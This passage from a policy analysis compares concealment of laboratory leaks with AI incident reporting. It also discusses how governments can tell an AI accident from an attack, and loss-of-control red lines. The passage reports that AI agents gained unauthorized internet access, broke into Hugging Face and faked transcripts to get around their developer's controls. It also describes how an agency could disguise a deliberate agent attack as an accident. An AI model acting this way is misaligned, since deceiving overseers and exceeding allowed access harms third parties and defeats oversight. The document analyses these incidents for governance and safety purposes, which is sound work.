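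The World Health Organization (WHO) ruled out a laboratory accident at the time, after Soviet and Chinese laboratories said they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time. Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial that went wrong is more plausible than a laboratory accident. Three places in China reported almost identical viruses at nearly the same time. Many samples could not multiply at higher temperatures, a typical feature of weakened vaccine viruses. A prominent Chinese virologist also told a colleague that the strain came from trials on several thousand military recruits. Rozo and Gronvall cannot exclude a deliberate release but consider it unlikely.

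Dhawan and colleagues treat an accidental release during laboratory work as established, while *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* treats both a laboratory accident and a vaccine trial as possible. Nearly fifty years later, no government has accepted responsibility.

### Quicker admissions in Beijing, Pirbright and Lanzhou

SARS, a severe lung disease, killed nearly 800 people in 2003, after China at first concealed how far it had spread. In late March 2004, a student fell ill after working at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing. She infected a nurse and took a train home to Anhui province, where her mother caught the disease and died. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) states that China reported the new outbreak on 22 April. CIDRAP News' *New SARS cases in China may stem from lab* (2004) shows that a possible link to the laboratory was public by the next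 day.

The authorities quarantined hundreds of people and stopped the SARS outbreak at nine cases. WHO praised the response but had serious concerns about safety at the institute, CIDRAP News reported in *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (2004). WHO investigators could not find a single source of infection. *Officials punished for SARS virus leak* (Zhang, 2004) reported that the government punished five senior officials for negligence on 1 July. Among other failings, the center running the institute had not promptly reported its researchers' illnesses. Investigators later found two more infections from February. Both patients had been in hospital at the time, and Dhawan and colleagues suggest that the institute may have kept quiet about them.

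Britain was even faster with foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people but is ruinous for livestock farmers. Tests confirmed the disease on a farm in Surrey on 3 August 2007, according to *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), a review for the British government. The next day scientists identified the strain, which in Britain was known to exist only at nearby Pirbright, where a government-funded institute and the vaccine company Merial shared a site. The government immediately ordered two independent reviews. On 7 August an official report found a "strong probability" that the virus came from the site, according to CIDRAP News' *Lab leak likely caused UK foot-and-mouth outbreak* (2007).

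A month later the reviews concluded that the virus had probably leaked from the drains and that vehicles had then carried contaminated soil towards the farm. The outbreak reached eight farms and cost an estimated £200 million. Britain acknowledged the leak, but had failed to prevent it even though the damage to the drains was known before the outbreak. In November a faulty valve released the virus into the drains again, but by then Merial's license depended on improvements to the drains, and they did not leak.

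A state-owned plant in Lanzhou, in northwestern China, used expired disinfectant while making vaccines against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that causes fever and joint pain and can become chronic. Bacteria escaped in the plant's exhaust between 24 July and 20 August 2019. Staff and students at a neighboring research institute tested positive in November, and on 26 December officials named the plant as the source. They offered residents free blood tests but did not publish the results, according to Caixin's *A Year On, a Quieter Outbreak Still Sickens Thousands in Northwest China* (2020).

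Lanzhou's official count of brucellosis infections stood at 203 positive tests until 15 September 2020. That day, one day after an article about the outbreak appeared, the city confirmed 3,245 infections, according to Caixin's *Northwest China’s Lanzhou Finally Recognizes Extent of Last Year’s Brucellosis Outbreak* (2020). *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* reports that 10,528 people had tested positive for antibodies by the end of November. The delay harmed patients. Doctors told Caixin that patients have a very good chance of a cure within six months of infection, but many residents had not been diagnosed by then.

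| Outbreak | Known harm | First official admission | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Influenza, 1977** | A worldwide epidemic; estimates of deaths vary widely | None | Origin still disputed |
| **Sverdlovsk, 1979** | At least 66 deaths | May 1992 | 13 years |
| **Beijing, 2004** | 11 infections, one death | April 2004 | About four weeks after the student fell ill |
| **Pirbright, 2007** | Eight farms infected | August 2007 | One to three weeks after the virus escaped |
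| **Lanzhou, 2019** | 10,528 positive antibody tests | December 2019 | Four months after the leak ended; nearly 13 months for a fuller count |

The two escapes that governments admitted fastest involved diseases that spread easily, so doctors or vets would soon have found more cases. Anthrax and brucellosis hardly ever pass from person to person, so officials could hope an outbreak would fade before outsiders understood it. The 1977 influenza was highly contagious but difficult to trace to any one laboratory.

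COVID-19 cannot serve as an example of either a hidden escape or a false accusation, because its origin remains unresolved. Dhawan and colleagues report that a WHO advisory group considers spread from animals the best-supported explanation but cannot rule out a laboratory accident, because it did not get all the information it requested. The first known cluster was in Wuhan, which has two major coronavirus research centers, and several early patients had no link to the city's animal market. Investigators found the virus around stalls that sold wildlife, but they could not tell whether animals or people had brought it there. American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin, mostly with low confidence.

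### When does it pay to hide an accident?

Suppose that a government must pay a penalty A if it reports an accident. This could include compensation, lost trade and embarrassment as well as formal sanctions. If it hides the accident, other countries find out with probability p and impose a penalty C, which covers both the accident and the concealment. A government that wants to keep its expected cost down reports if:

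A < p·C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, p is 0.3 and C is 200. The government would lose 100 by reporting the accident and an average of 0.3 × 200 = 60 by hiding it, so it hides it. If other countries lower the penalty for a reported accident to 40 and leave C alone, the government reports. If better monitoring raised p to 0.6, the government would lose an average of 120 by hiding the accident, so it would report even if the penalty for reporting stayed at 100.

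If the penalty is the same for governments that confess and governments that are caught, hiding is always cheaper unless discovery is certain. There has to be an extra penalty for concealment, S, so that C = A + S. Substituting this into the condition shows how large the extra penalty must be:

S > A·(1 − p)/p

For an accident that costs 100 to report, S must exceed about 11 if the chance of discovery is 90 percent, 233 if it is 30 percent, and 900 if it is 10 percent. This may help explain why the British government reported the Pirbright outbreak. Reporting was expensive because it brought a ban on meat and livestock exports, but sick cattle a few kilometers from the only known source of the strain were almost impossible to hide.

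Accidents and concealment therefore need separate penalties, with a much heavier one for concealment. A light penalty for accidents gives governments less reason to be careful, but they can also face penalties for breaking safety rules, whether or not an accident follows. A government might then conceal an accident if reporting it would reveal a broken rule.

The Soviet Union faced an extreme form of this problem. Suppose that reporting the accident at Sverdlovsk would have led to a loss of 340 units, 40 for the accident and 300 for the exposure of its weapons program. If a cover-up had a 0.3 probability of being discovered, and discovery would have led to a loss of 500, the expected loss from hiding the accident was only 150. Even with a complete pardon for the accident, the loss from reporting would have been twice the expected loss from hiding.

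A treaty on AI could also give governments a reason to hide accidents. Suppose it banned building systems that can copy themselves, and a government's secret system escaped and began doing so. The government could not warn other countries without admitting that it had built the system. The treaty could promise lower penalties to governments that reveal a breach by promptly warning others, but some governments might then break the ban on purpose and confess only when something went wrong.

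### The duties that followed Chernobyl and SARS

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government issued a short statement only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By September governments had agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happened must then notify the affected countries "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, exact place and nature of the accident, and share any information that would help others limit the damage.

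The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident, and it makes reporting voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons. Compliance has been uneven. Japan informed the IAEA about the trouble at its Fukushima plant on the day of the 2011 earthquake. But in autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that an accident had happened. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report.

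China's concealment of SARS helped bring about a similar reform in public health. In 2003 the International Health Regulations required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report a new disease. Under the 2005 version, a state has 48 hours to assess an unusual health event and another 24 to notify WHO if it may be an international emergency. These deadlines apply whatever the event's origin, so they cover laboratory escapes. WHO may also ask a government to confirm unofficial reports, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours.

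Governments have often missed these deadlines. WHO asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January. In 2019 WHO publicly complained that Tanzania had not shared details of suspected Ebola cases. Dhawan and colleagues note that the Regulations carry no tangible penalties, whereas a country that is slow to report an animal disease risks immediate trade bans and fines.

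Governments have sometimes suffered for reporting disease threats. South Africa told WHO about the omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The South African government complained that the country was being punished for its skill at detecting variants. In the model's terms, A was high and S was close to zero, so honest reporting depended mainly on the chance of discovery and on governments' goodwill.

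### Who had to report the July break-in?

OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. That delay was short compared with those after laboratory escapes, and for most of it OpenAI apparently did not know. But as Cameron points out in *The five-day gap*, a victim may have to make decisions about its insurers, its customers and the police before it knows whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test. Hugging Face treated the attack as a crime. Commercial AI models refused to analyze the evidence because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to use a freely available model on its own computers.

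OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the incident. The United States has no federal reporting requirement, as Covino and colleagues note. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the July break-in may not count. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed.

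The fourth kind requires no injury, but three conditions must all be met. First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Second, it must have done so outside a test designed to elicit that behavior. Third, the way it did so must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguably met and the third was the hardest to satisfy. The agents' faked transcripts, which came to light later, strengthen the case for deception, but it remains doubtful that the third condition was met.

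California gives a developer 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law was not due to take effect until 2027. Even when the laws apply, they require little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI disclosed far more to the public in its voluntary reports.

The European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, and expressly includes cyberattacks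 and cases in which a model copies out its own weights. It is less clear how far these rules apply to a research model that a company never meant to release, although one of the two models in the July attack was already on sale.

The main change since July is the Commission's power to fine these developers, which was due to begin on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. In September, national leaders jointly called for shared incident reports, but their call is not binding.

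Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that are surprising or reveal a security failure, even if nobody is harmed, and they want the rules to cover models that companies use only internally. Under such rules, the developer would have had to report the agents' first unauthorized internet access in May 2026. Like the damaged drains at Pirbright, that access was a warning, and an outsider who learned of it might have asked why the tests were continuing. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice followed by a full report, with confidentiality for trade secrets. They warn against tying the duty to report to optional risk assessments, because a company could avoid reporting by skipping the assessment.

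Anthropic's search of its old test runs is a partial exception to the model of concealment. The company disclosed break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed, so the chance of discovery was probably low. But it faced no legal penalty for the disclosure, and after OpenAI's announcement it could present the search as responsible behavior. A company that expected a large fine might not have searched its old runs.

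### Where the comparison fails

A virus or bacterium multiplies wherever it finds a suitable host, and a leak of less than a gram can kill dozens of people. Nobody can retrieve anthrax spores once they are in the air. The July agents did not copy themselves, and they depended on computers at OpenAI to run the models, so the company could stop them by shutting those models down. If a model copied its weights to other people's machines, shutting it down at OpenAI would no longer be enough. Outbreaks also tend to slow as people become immune or farmers cull infected animals, but a stored copy of a model can stay usable indefinitely.

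It is also harder to know whom to warn about an AI agent. At Sverdlovsk the wind determined who was in danger, and a nuclear regulator can predict roughly where fallout will land. An AI agent can attack a company on another continent, and its developer may not know which company until it reads the agent's records. Copying the nuclear convention's duty to notify "affected" countries would therefore work badly in the first few days. Developers would need to warn a central body that could alert everyone.

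Much of the evidence of a pathogen's escape is outside the laboratory. Meselson and colleagues reconstructed the Sverdlovsk leak more than a decade later without any records from the military facility. Some of the best evidence about an AI escape, however, is in the developer's own records. Because these can disappear during repairs, as the agents' early notes did at OpenAI, a law on reporting AI incidents would need to make developers keep them.

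## How can a government tell an accident from an attack?

If an AI agent shuts down a country's hospitals, the government may have to respond before it sees the developer's records, which might show that the agent escaped by accident. If it retaliates for an accident, it could turn a safety failure into a conflict that neither side wanted. If it excuses an attack that the other side presents as an accident, the attacker keeps what it gained and may try again.

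The more a government guards against one mistake, the more it risks the other. Let q be the probability, in its judgment, that the harm was deliberate. Let R be the cost of retaliating for an accident and E the cost of excusing an attack. Retaliation is the better choice if:

q·E > (1 − q)·R, or equivalently q > R/(R + E)

A government can mistakenly retaliate for an accident or fail to retaliate for an attack. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should retaliate once it is more than 50 percent sure that the incident was an attack. If retaliating for an accident is four times as bad, it should wait until it is 80 percent sure. Between nuclear powers, retaliating for an accident could start a war, which pushes the threshold close to certainty. But leaders who fear looking weak, or who expect further attacks, will see failing to retaliate as a worse mistake and act on less evidence.

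Purely defensive steps, such as disconnecting the hospitals or blocking the agent's traffic, make sense whether or not anybody ordered the attack. Intent matters when the government wants to act against the other state, partly because international law permits countermeasures only against a state that has violated it.

### Why a lenient rule invites lies

If states forgave every accident, they would avoid some needless conflicts but also reward false excuses. Suppose an attack is worth G to the attacker, and the victim imposes a penalty F if it recognizes the attack for what it is. The attacker claims that it was an accident, and the victim believes this with probability c. The attack pays if:

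G > (1 − c)·F

With G at 30 and F at 100, a government gains by attacking and claiming an accident once victims believe more than 70 percent of such claims. A claim of accident without evidence also provides no information, because guilty and innocent governments would both make it. A victim who was 20 percent sure of an attack before the claim should still be 20 percent sure afterwards.

AI makes it unusually plausible for a government to claim that an attack was an accident. It has been widely known since the summer of 2026 that agents can attack third parties without orders, and a guilty government could cite the break-in at Hugging Face as a precedent. It could also arrange for the excuse to be partly true. An intelligence agency might give an agent a vague task, weak containment and a reason to look for passwords near a rival's power grid, then say honestly that nobody had told the agent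 to attack the grid. Investigators would find no such order in the transcripts, so they would have to judge the agency by how it had set up the system.

One remedy is to make accidents cost something too. If a state must pay compensation D whenever the victim accepts its claim, the attack pays only if:

G > c·D + (1 − c)·F

With D at 30 or more, the attack in the example is never worthwhile, however gullible the victim. But an attacker's gain can be much larger than the damage it does. Stolen military plans may be worth far more than the cost of cleaning the computers that held them. A high charge for real accidents would also give governments more reason to hide them.

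### The missile India fired by mistake

In March 2022, nuclear-armed Pakistan had to judge a claim by India, its nuclear-armed rival, that a missile launch was an accident. At 6:43 p.m. on 9 March, Pakistan's air defenses detected a fast object over India that then turned towards Pakistan. It was a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile. Pakistan's military said it flew 124 kilometers through Pakistani airspace at 40,000 feet, as reported in The National Interest's *How India’s Misguided Missile Could Have Sparked a Nuclear War*. It came down near the city of Mian Channu at 6:50, damaging property but killing nobody.

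Pakistan announced on 10 March that the missile had entered its territory. India acknowledged this only on the 11th, two days after the launch. Kimball reports in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that India's defense ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and ordered a high-level inquiry. The two armed forces had a hotline for such emergencies, but India did not use it. According to an analysis from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, India instead shut down missile systems to prevent further launches. A 2007 agreement requires the two countries to notify each other of accidents with nuclear weapons, but this missile carried no warhead.

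Pakistani officials complained that India had said nothing for more than 24 hours. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* reports that Pakistan's military spokesman still called the missile "certainly unarmed", attributed no intention to India and left India to explain. Pakistan may have been less calm in private. USIP, a peace institute founded by the US Congress, mentions later reports that Pakistan had prepared a retaliatory strike but held back.

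India's explanation cannot account for that restraint, because it came two days after the flight, which Pakistan had tracked for seven minutes. Pakistan had to rely on what it could observe, which was that one missile had arrived without exploding and no others followed. In South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell*, the analyst points out that there were also no matching Indian troop movements or intercepted "chatter". This evidence was persuasive because India could not easily have faked it. A government about to start a war would normally prepare for the enemy's response, and some of those preparations would be visible.

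The timing also helped. O'Donnell considers both countries exceptionally fortunate that the launch did not happen during a crisis like the one in 2019, when they bombed each other's territory. In a crisis, Pakistan would already have thought an attack likely and would have had little time to reconsider. A missile from India can reach Pakistan's capital in five to ten minutes, according to CNDP India's *India's inadvertent missile launch underscores the risk of accidental nuclear warfare*.

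India supplied little evidence. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation, but no other country had backed the demand when the Hudson Institute discussed it. India investigated alone, and in August 2022 it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. So the launch was at least partly human error, not just the malfunction India had first described. A government can truthfully say it meant no harm and still be wrong about the cause, and this is even more likely in the first days of an AI incident.

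Some analysts never believed India's claim that the launch was an accident. Another Atlantic Council article argues that air force personnel may have wanted to lure Pakistan into mobilizing, or to test whether the missile could evade its air defenses, and treats the unused hotline as a sign of bad motives. The lack of other military activity is evidence against a plan to provoke a crisis, but weaker evidence against a secret test, which would not require any. Both theories would be less plausible if India had called Pakistan on the evening of the launch.

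### Human authority and an emergency line

A government attacked by a runaway AI system would have less evidence of intent than Pakistan had in 2022, when India accidentally fired a missile into its territory. Radar shows roughly where a missile came from, and the wreckage shows whether it was armed. An AI agent can attack through rented computers in a third country, and its traffic may look the same whether or not somebody ordered the attack.

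In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) proposed ways for the United States and China to handle such cases. Security scholars Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wrote the paper after both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarizes it.

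Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under somebody else's control, and the victim might not know whether the other government had ordered the attack. Jiang's similar red lines would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same phrase for different amounts of machine autonomy.

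These rules would make a claim of accident a weaker excuse. If a government has promised that only people will start such attacks, saying that its system acted alone means admitting that it lost the control it promised to keep, so it can't expect complete forgiveness. A rival would therefore gain less from falsely claiming an accident, but a government that really had lost control would also have more to lose by admitting it.

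Jiang's other proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries about automated exchanges in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Often "still under investigation" would be the only honest answer, since OpenAI took days to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

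A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who has questioned the value of the existing US–China military line because Chinese officials refused American calls during the balloon episode of February 2023. She argues that junior Chinese officers cannot respond on their own initiative, and that nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, "which may take days if not longer".

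China said publicly that the balloon was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. The United States called it a spy balloon and shot it down. General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, later said that wind probably had carried it there. So China's account of the route may have been true even if its account of the purpose was false. Its military declined the chance to explain either. For AI incidents, the two governments could reduce Freeman's problem by agreeing on a few standard messages that a duty officer may send without permission, starting with "we are investigating".

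### The channel that Washington and Beijing announced

Neither government has publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals, but within weeks they agreed to something like the hotline. On 25 September, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day in nearly the same words but kept the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

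Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, partly answered this on 10 November, when he said each government would use the channel to warn the other promptly if something went seriously wrong with one of its own models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

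Ten days later, after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how that would work by 28 November, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In early December the incident channel still appeared to be at the planning stage.

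Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that the agreement includes no enforcement or verification. She would judge it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely. By that standard, a working channel would be worth having because a quick message can give governments more time, but it would not show whether the message was true. A guilty government could send the same message, so the victim needs evidence that would be hard for a guilty government to provide.

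### What opening the logs would prove

An AI system's logs could help a government tell an accident from an attack. They can contain the system's instructions, its actions and often the reasoning it wrote down, so a state that ordered an attack has much more to fear from an inspection than one that had an accident. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 20 percent of incidents are deliberate, and that innocent states open their logs 80 percent of the time and guilty states 10 percent of the time. The probability that an incident was deliberate then falls to about 3 percent if the state opens its logs and rises to about 53 percent if it doesn't.

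Of 1,000 such incidents, 800 are accidents and 200 are attacks. The innocent states open their logs in 640 cases and the guilty ones in 20, so a victim whose rival opens its logs should put the chance of an attack at 20/660, or about 3 percent. The innocent states refuse in 160 cases and the guilty ones in 180, so after a refusal the chance is 180/340, or about 53 percent. The victim can make these estimates from the rival's decision alone, without reading the logs.

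The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each of the other rows changes one of them.

| Situation | Chance of an attack beforehand | Innocent state opens its logs | Guilty state opens its logs | Chance after opening | Chance after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 20% | 80% | 10% | 3% | 53% |
| **Logs are easy to forge** | 20% | 80% | 60% | 16% | 33% |
| **Innocent states are secretive** | 20% | 20% | 10% | 11% | 22% |
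| **The two states are in a crisis** | 60% | 80% | 10% | 16% | 87% |

In the original example, a government that retaliates once an attack is 50 percent likely would retaliate after a refusal, although nearly half the states that refuse are innocent. A government that waits until an attack is 80 percent likely would hold back, except in a crisis. If innocent states are secretive, a refusal is only weak evidence of an attack, because almost every state refuses.

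Logs also take time to read. The outside investigators of the July break-in needed six days, even with OpenAI's cooperation. An inspection could therefore stop a dispute from growing over the following weeks, but it would be too slow to help a leader who had ten minutes to decide.

### What would make a claim of accident believable

A government could offer four things, including access to logs. Each would hurt an attacker more than an innocent state, at least in some circumstances, and each requires the government to give something up.

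| Offer | Why an attacker would be reluctant | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| **Early notice** | It warns the victim while the attack may still be working | Reveals that the system exists and which networks it can enter |
| **Access to logs** | They may contain orders, or show that somebody watched and let the system continue | Reveals instructions, hacking methods, unpublished software flaws and possibly other targets |
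| **Shutting the system down** | It ends whatever the attacker was still gaining | Lets the rival learn which computers ran the system, and what else stops when they do |
| **Compensation** | It takes back some or all of the profit | Little for the state that pays, but the victim has to disclose what it lost |

The value of the first and third offers depends on when they are made. Notice is most convincing when it comes before the victim has detected anything, as when Anthropic told two organizations about break-ins they had missed. An attacker that already has what it wanted can give notice and shut its system down without losing anything.

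Governments could make logs less risky to share and harder to forge. Neutral experts could read them and report only whether they contain an order to attack. A developer could also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs with a third party every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if somebody later altered the logs. The fingerprint would not expose a developer that never logged the incriminating instructions.

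These methods suit commercial laboratories better than military ones. OpenAI could let outsiders read its transcripts because the secrets in them were mostly commercial. To prove that its agent had escaped by accident, a military cyber unit would have to reveal tools it was preparing to use against the country asking for proof. A victim would also be most likely to mistake a military unit's system for a weapon.

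## Are loss-of-control red lines better seen as mutual safety agreements?

A government that would never show a rival its hacking tools may still want that rival to keep its AI systems under control, and it wants to keep control of its own. A government that lost control would gain no territory or secrets from it, and its own citizens might be the first to suffer. A red line on loss of control could therefore work as a mutual safety agreement, in which rivals promise each other to prevent an outcome they both fear.

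A ban on runaway AI prohibits an outcome that a state signing it never wanted, unless the state hoped to use the danger to extract concessions. A chemical weapons ban, by contrast, requires a state to give up something it might have used, in return for its enemies doing the same. The AI ban protects a state from the other side's accidents. It also offers some protection from the state's own accidents, because ministers can cite the agreement when a company or a general wants to skip a precaution.

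In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, builds on this shared interest. She does not expect the two countries to agree soon about privacy, censorship or military AI, but she argues that neither would benefit from losing control of systems that can replicate, evade oversight or speed up the development of their own successors. She wants the two governments to agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. When the signs appeared, each government would slow or pause specified development work.

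Governments may still want to do things that make an accident likely, such as skipping tests, because the side that saves the most time may win the AI race.

### A game of restraint

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their most dangerous AI projects or race. A state that races alone believes it has a probability r of losing control. It gets 6 if it stays in control and 0 if it doesn't, so it expects an average payoff of 6(1 − r). The numbers are invented, and the table shows one state's payoffs.

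| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 6(1 − r) | 1 |

Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that the other side will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4p, and racing is worth 6(1 − r)p + (1 − p). Restraint is the better choice if:

p·(6r − 1) > 1

At r = 0.5, restraint is the better choice if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to restrain, and the two choices are equally good at exactly 50 percent. A state that sees racing as more dangerous needs less trust in the other side to justify restraint.

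| Perceived chance of losing control (r) | Value of racing alone | How likely the other side must be to restrain |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 4.8 | Racing is always better |
| **One third** | 4 | 100% |
| **40%** | 3.6 | 71% |
| **50%** | 3 | 50% |
| **75%** | 1.5 | 29% |

Below one third, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each state does better by racing, so both race and get 1, although both could have had 4. Above one third, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Each state then does what it expects the other to do, so they may both show restraint or both race.

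The model holds the other payoffs fixed for simplicity, but in reality a higher r would also make a joint race worse. If a joint race were worth 2(1 − r) instead of 1, a state that put r at 75 percent would need only a 17 percent chance that the other side would show restraint to prefer restraint itself. The threshold of one third would stay the same, because it comes from comparing 4 with 6(1 − r).

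In the model, losing control is also no worse than losing the race, since both are worth 0. If a government instead rated losing control at −20, its expected payoff from racing alone would be 6 − 26r, and restraint would become possible once r passed about 8 percent.

The two sides may disagree about the danger. Suppose State A puts r at 50 percent and State B puts it at 20 percent. State B races whatever State A does. If State A knows this, it races too, because 1 is better than 0. One confident government can therefore lead a more worried one to race. Agreement depends on both sides sharing beliefs about the risk and each knowing that the other holds them.

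### What the nuclear rivals agreed

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies with some interests in common, above all in avoiding a war neither wanted. They therefore defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that made war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. Getting rid of weapons was only one form of such cooperation. Some measures did not need a treaty, because one side could adopt them and hope the other would follow.

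Locks on nuclear weapons were a measure of this kind. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces, so that nobody could set one off without a code. That December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to do something similar. The locks made the Soviet Union safer too, and they were useful to the United States whether or not the Soviet Union fitted its own.

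No unauthorized nuclear detonation is publicly known. The locks may have helped prevent one, but none is known from before they were introduced either. The locks also depended on the people who held the codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, reported that for years the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it.

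On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. It included no inspections or penalties.

| Article | What each side promised | Could the other side check? |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | To maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons, and improve them as it saw fit | No |
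| **2** | To report at once any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and to try to make its own weapon harmless | Only if it detected the incident itself |
| **3** | To report at once if its warning systems picked up unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of war | Hardly |
| **4** | To announce missile launches that would leave its own territory in the other's direction | Yes, by watching for launches |
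| **5** | To act in other unexplained nuclear incidents so that the other side would not misread it; each could also offer or request information | Partly |
| **6** | To use mainly the hotline for urgent messages | Yes |
| **7** | To hold consultations about the agreement and possible amendments | Yes |
| **8 and 9** | That the agreement would have no end date and would start on signature | Yes |

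The evidence that this agreement worked is mixed. In November 1979, a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet missile attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, apparently learned of the false alarm from the press and complained to President Carter. But when a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire near Bermuda in October 1986, Moscow informed Washington within about a day. The agreement may have helped, but so may the embarrassment of Chernobyl, where Soviet silence had caused outrage five months earlier.

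The evidence is better for the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972. American and Soviet warships used to shadow each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other and to stop simulating attacks by aiming guns and missile launchers at the other side. The two navies also exchanged information about collisions and met every year to review the agreement.

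American officials later reported far fewer incidents than in the 1960s. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" in 1985. Relations were already improving in the early 1970s, which may explain part of the fall, but the agreement survived when relations deteriorated again. It did not prevent every accident; in 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the American aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

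These precedents show that enemies can cooperate on safety without trusting each other much. But neither agreement required either side to give up a weapon, and naval officers already knew how to avoid a collision. A promise to prevent loss of control might require a government to delay its best AI projects, and developers do not yet know how to guarantee that a system will stay under control.

### The call to slow down

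Around the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that it and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving AI. Within days, several industry leaders called for a slowdown.

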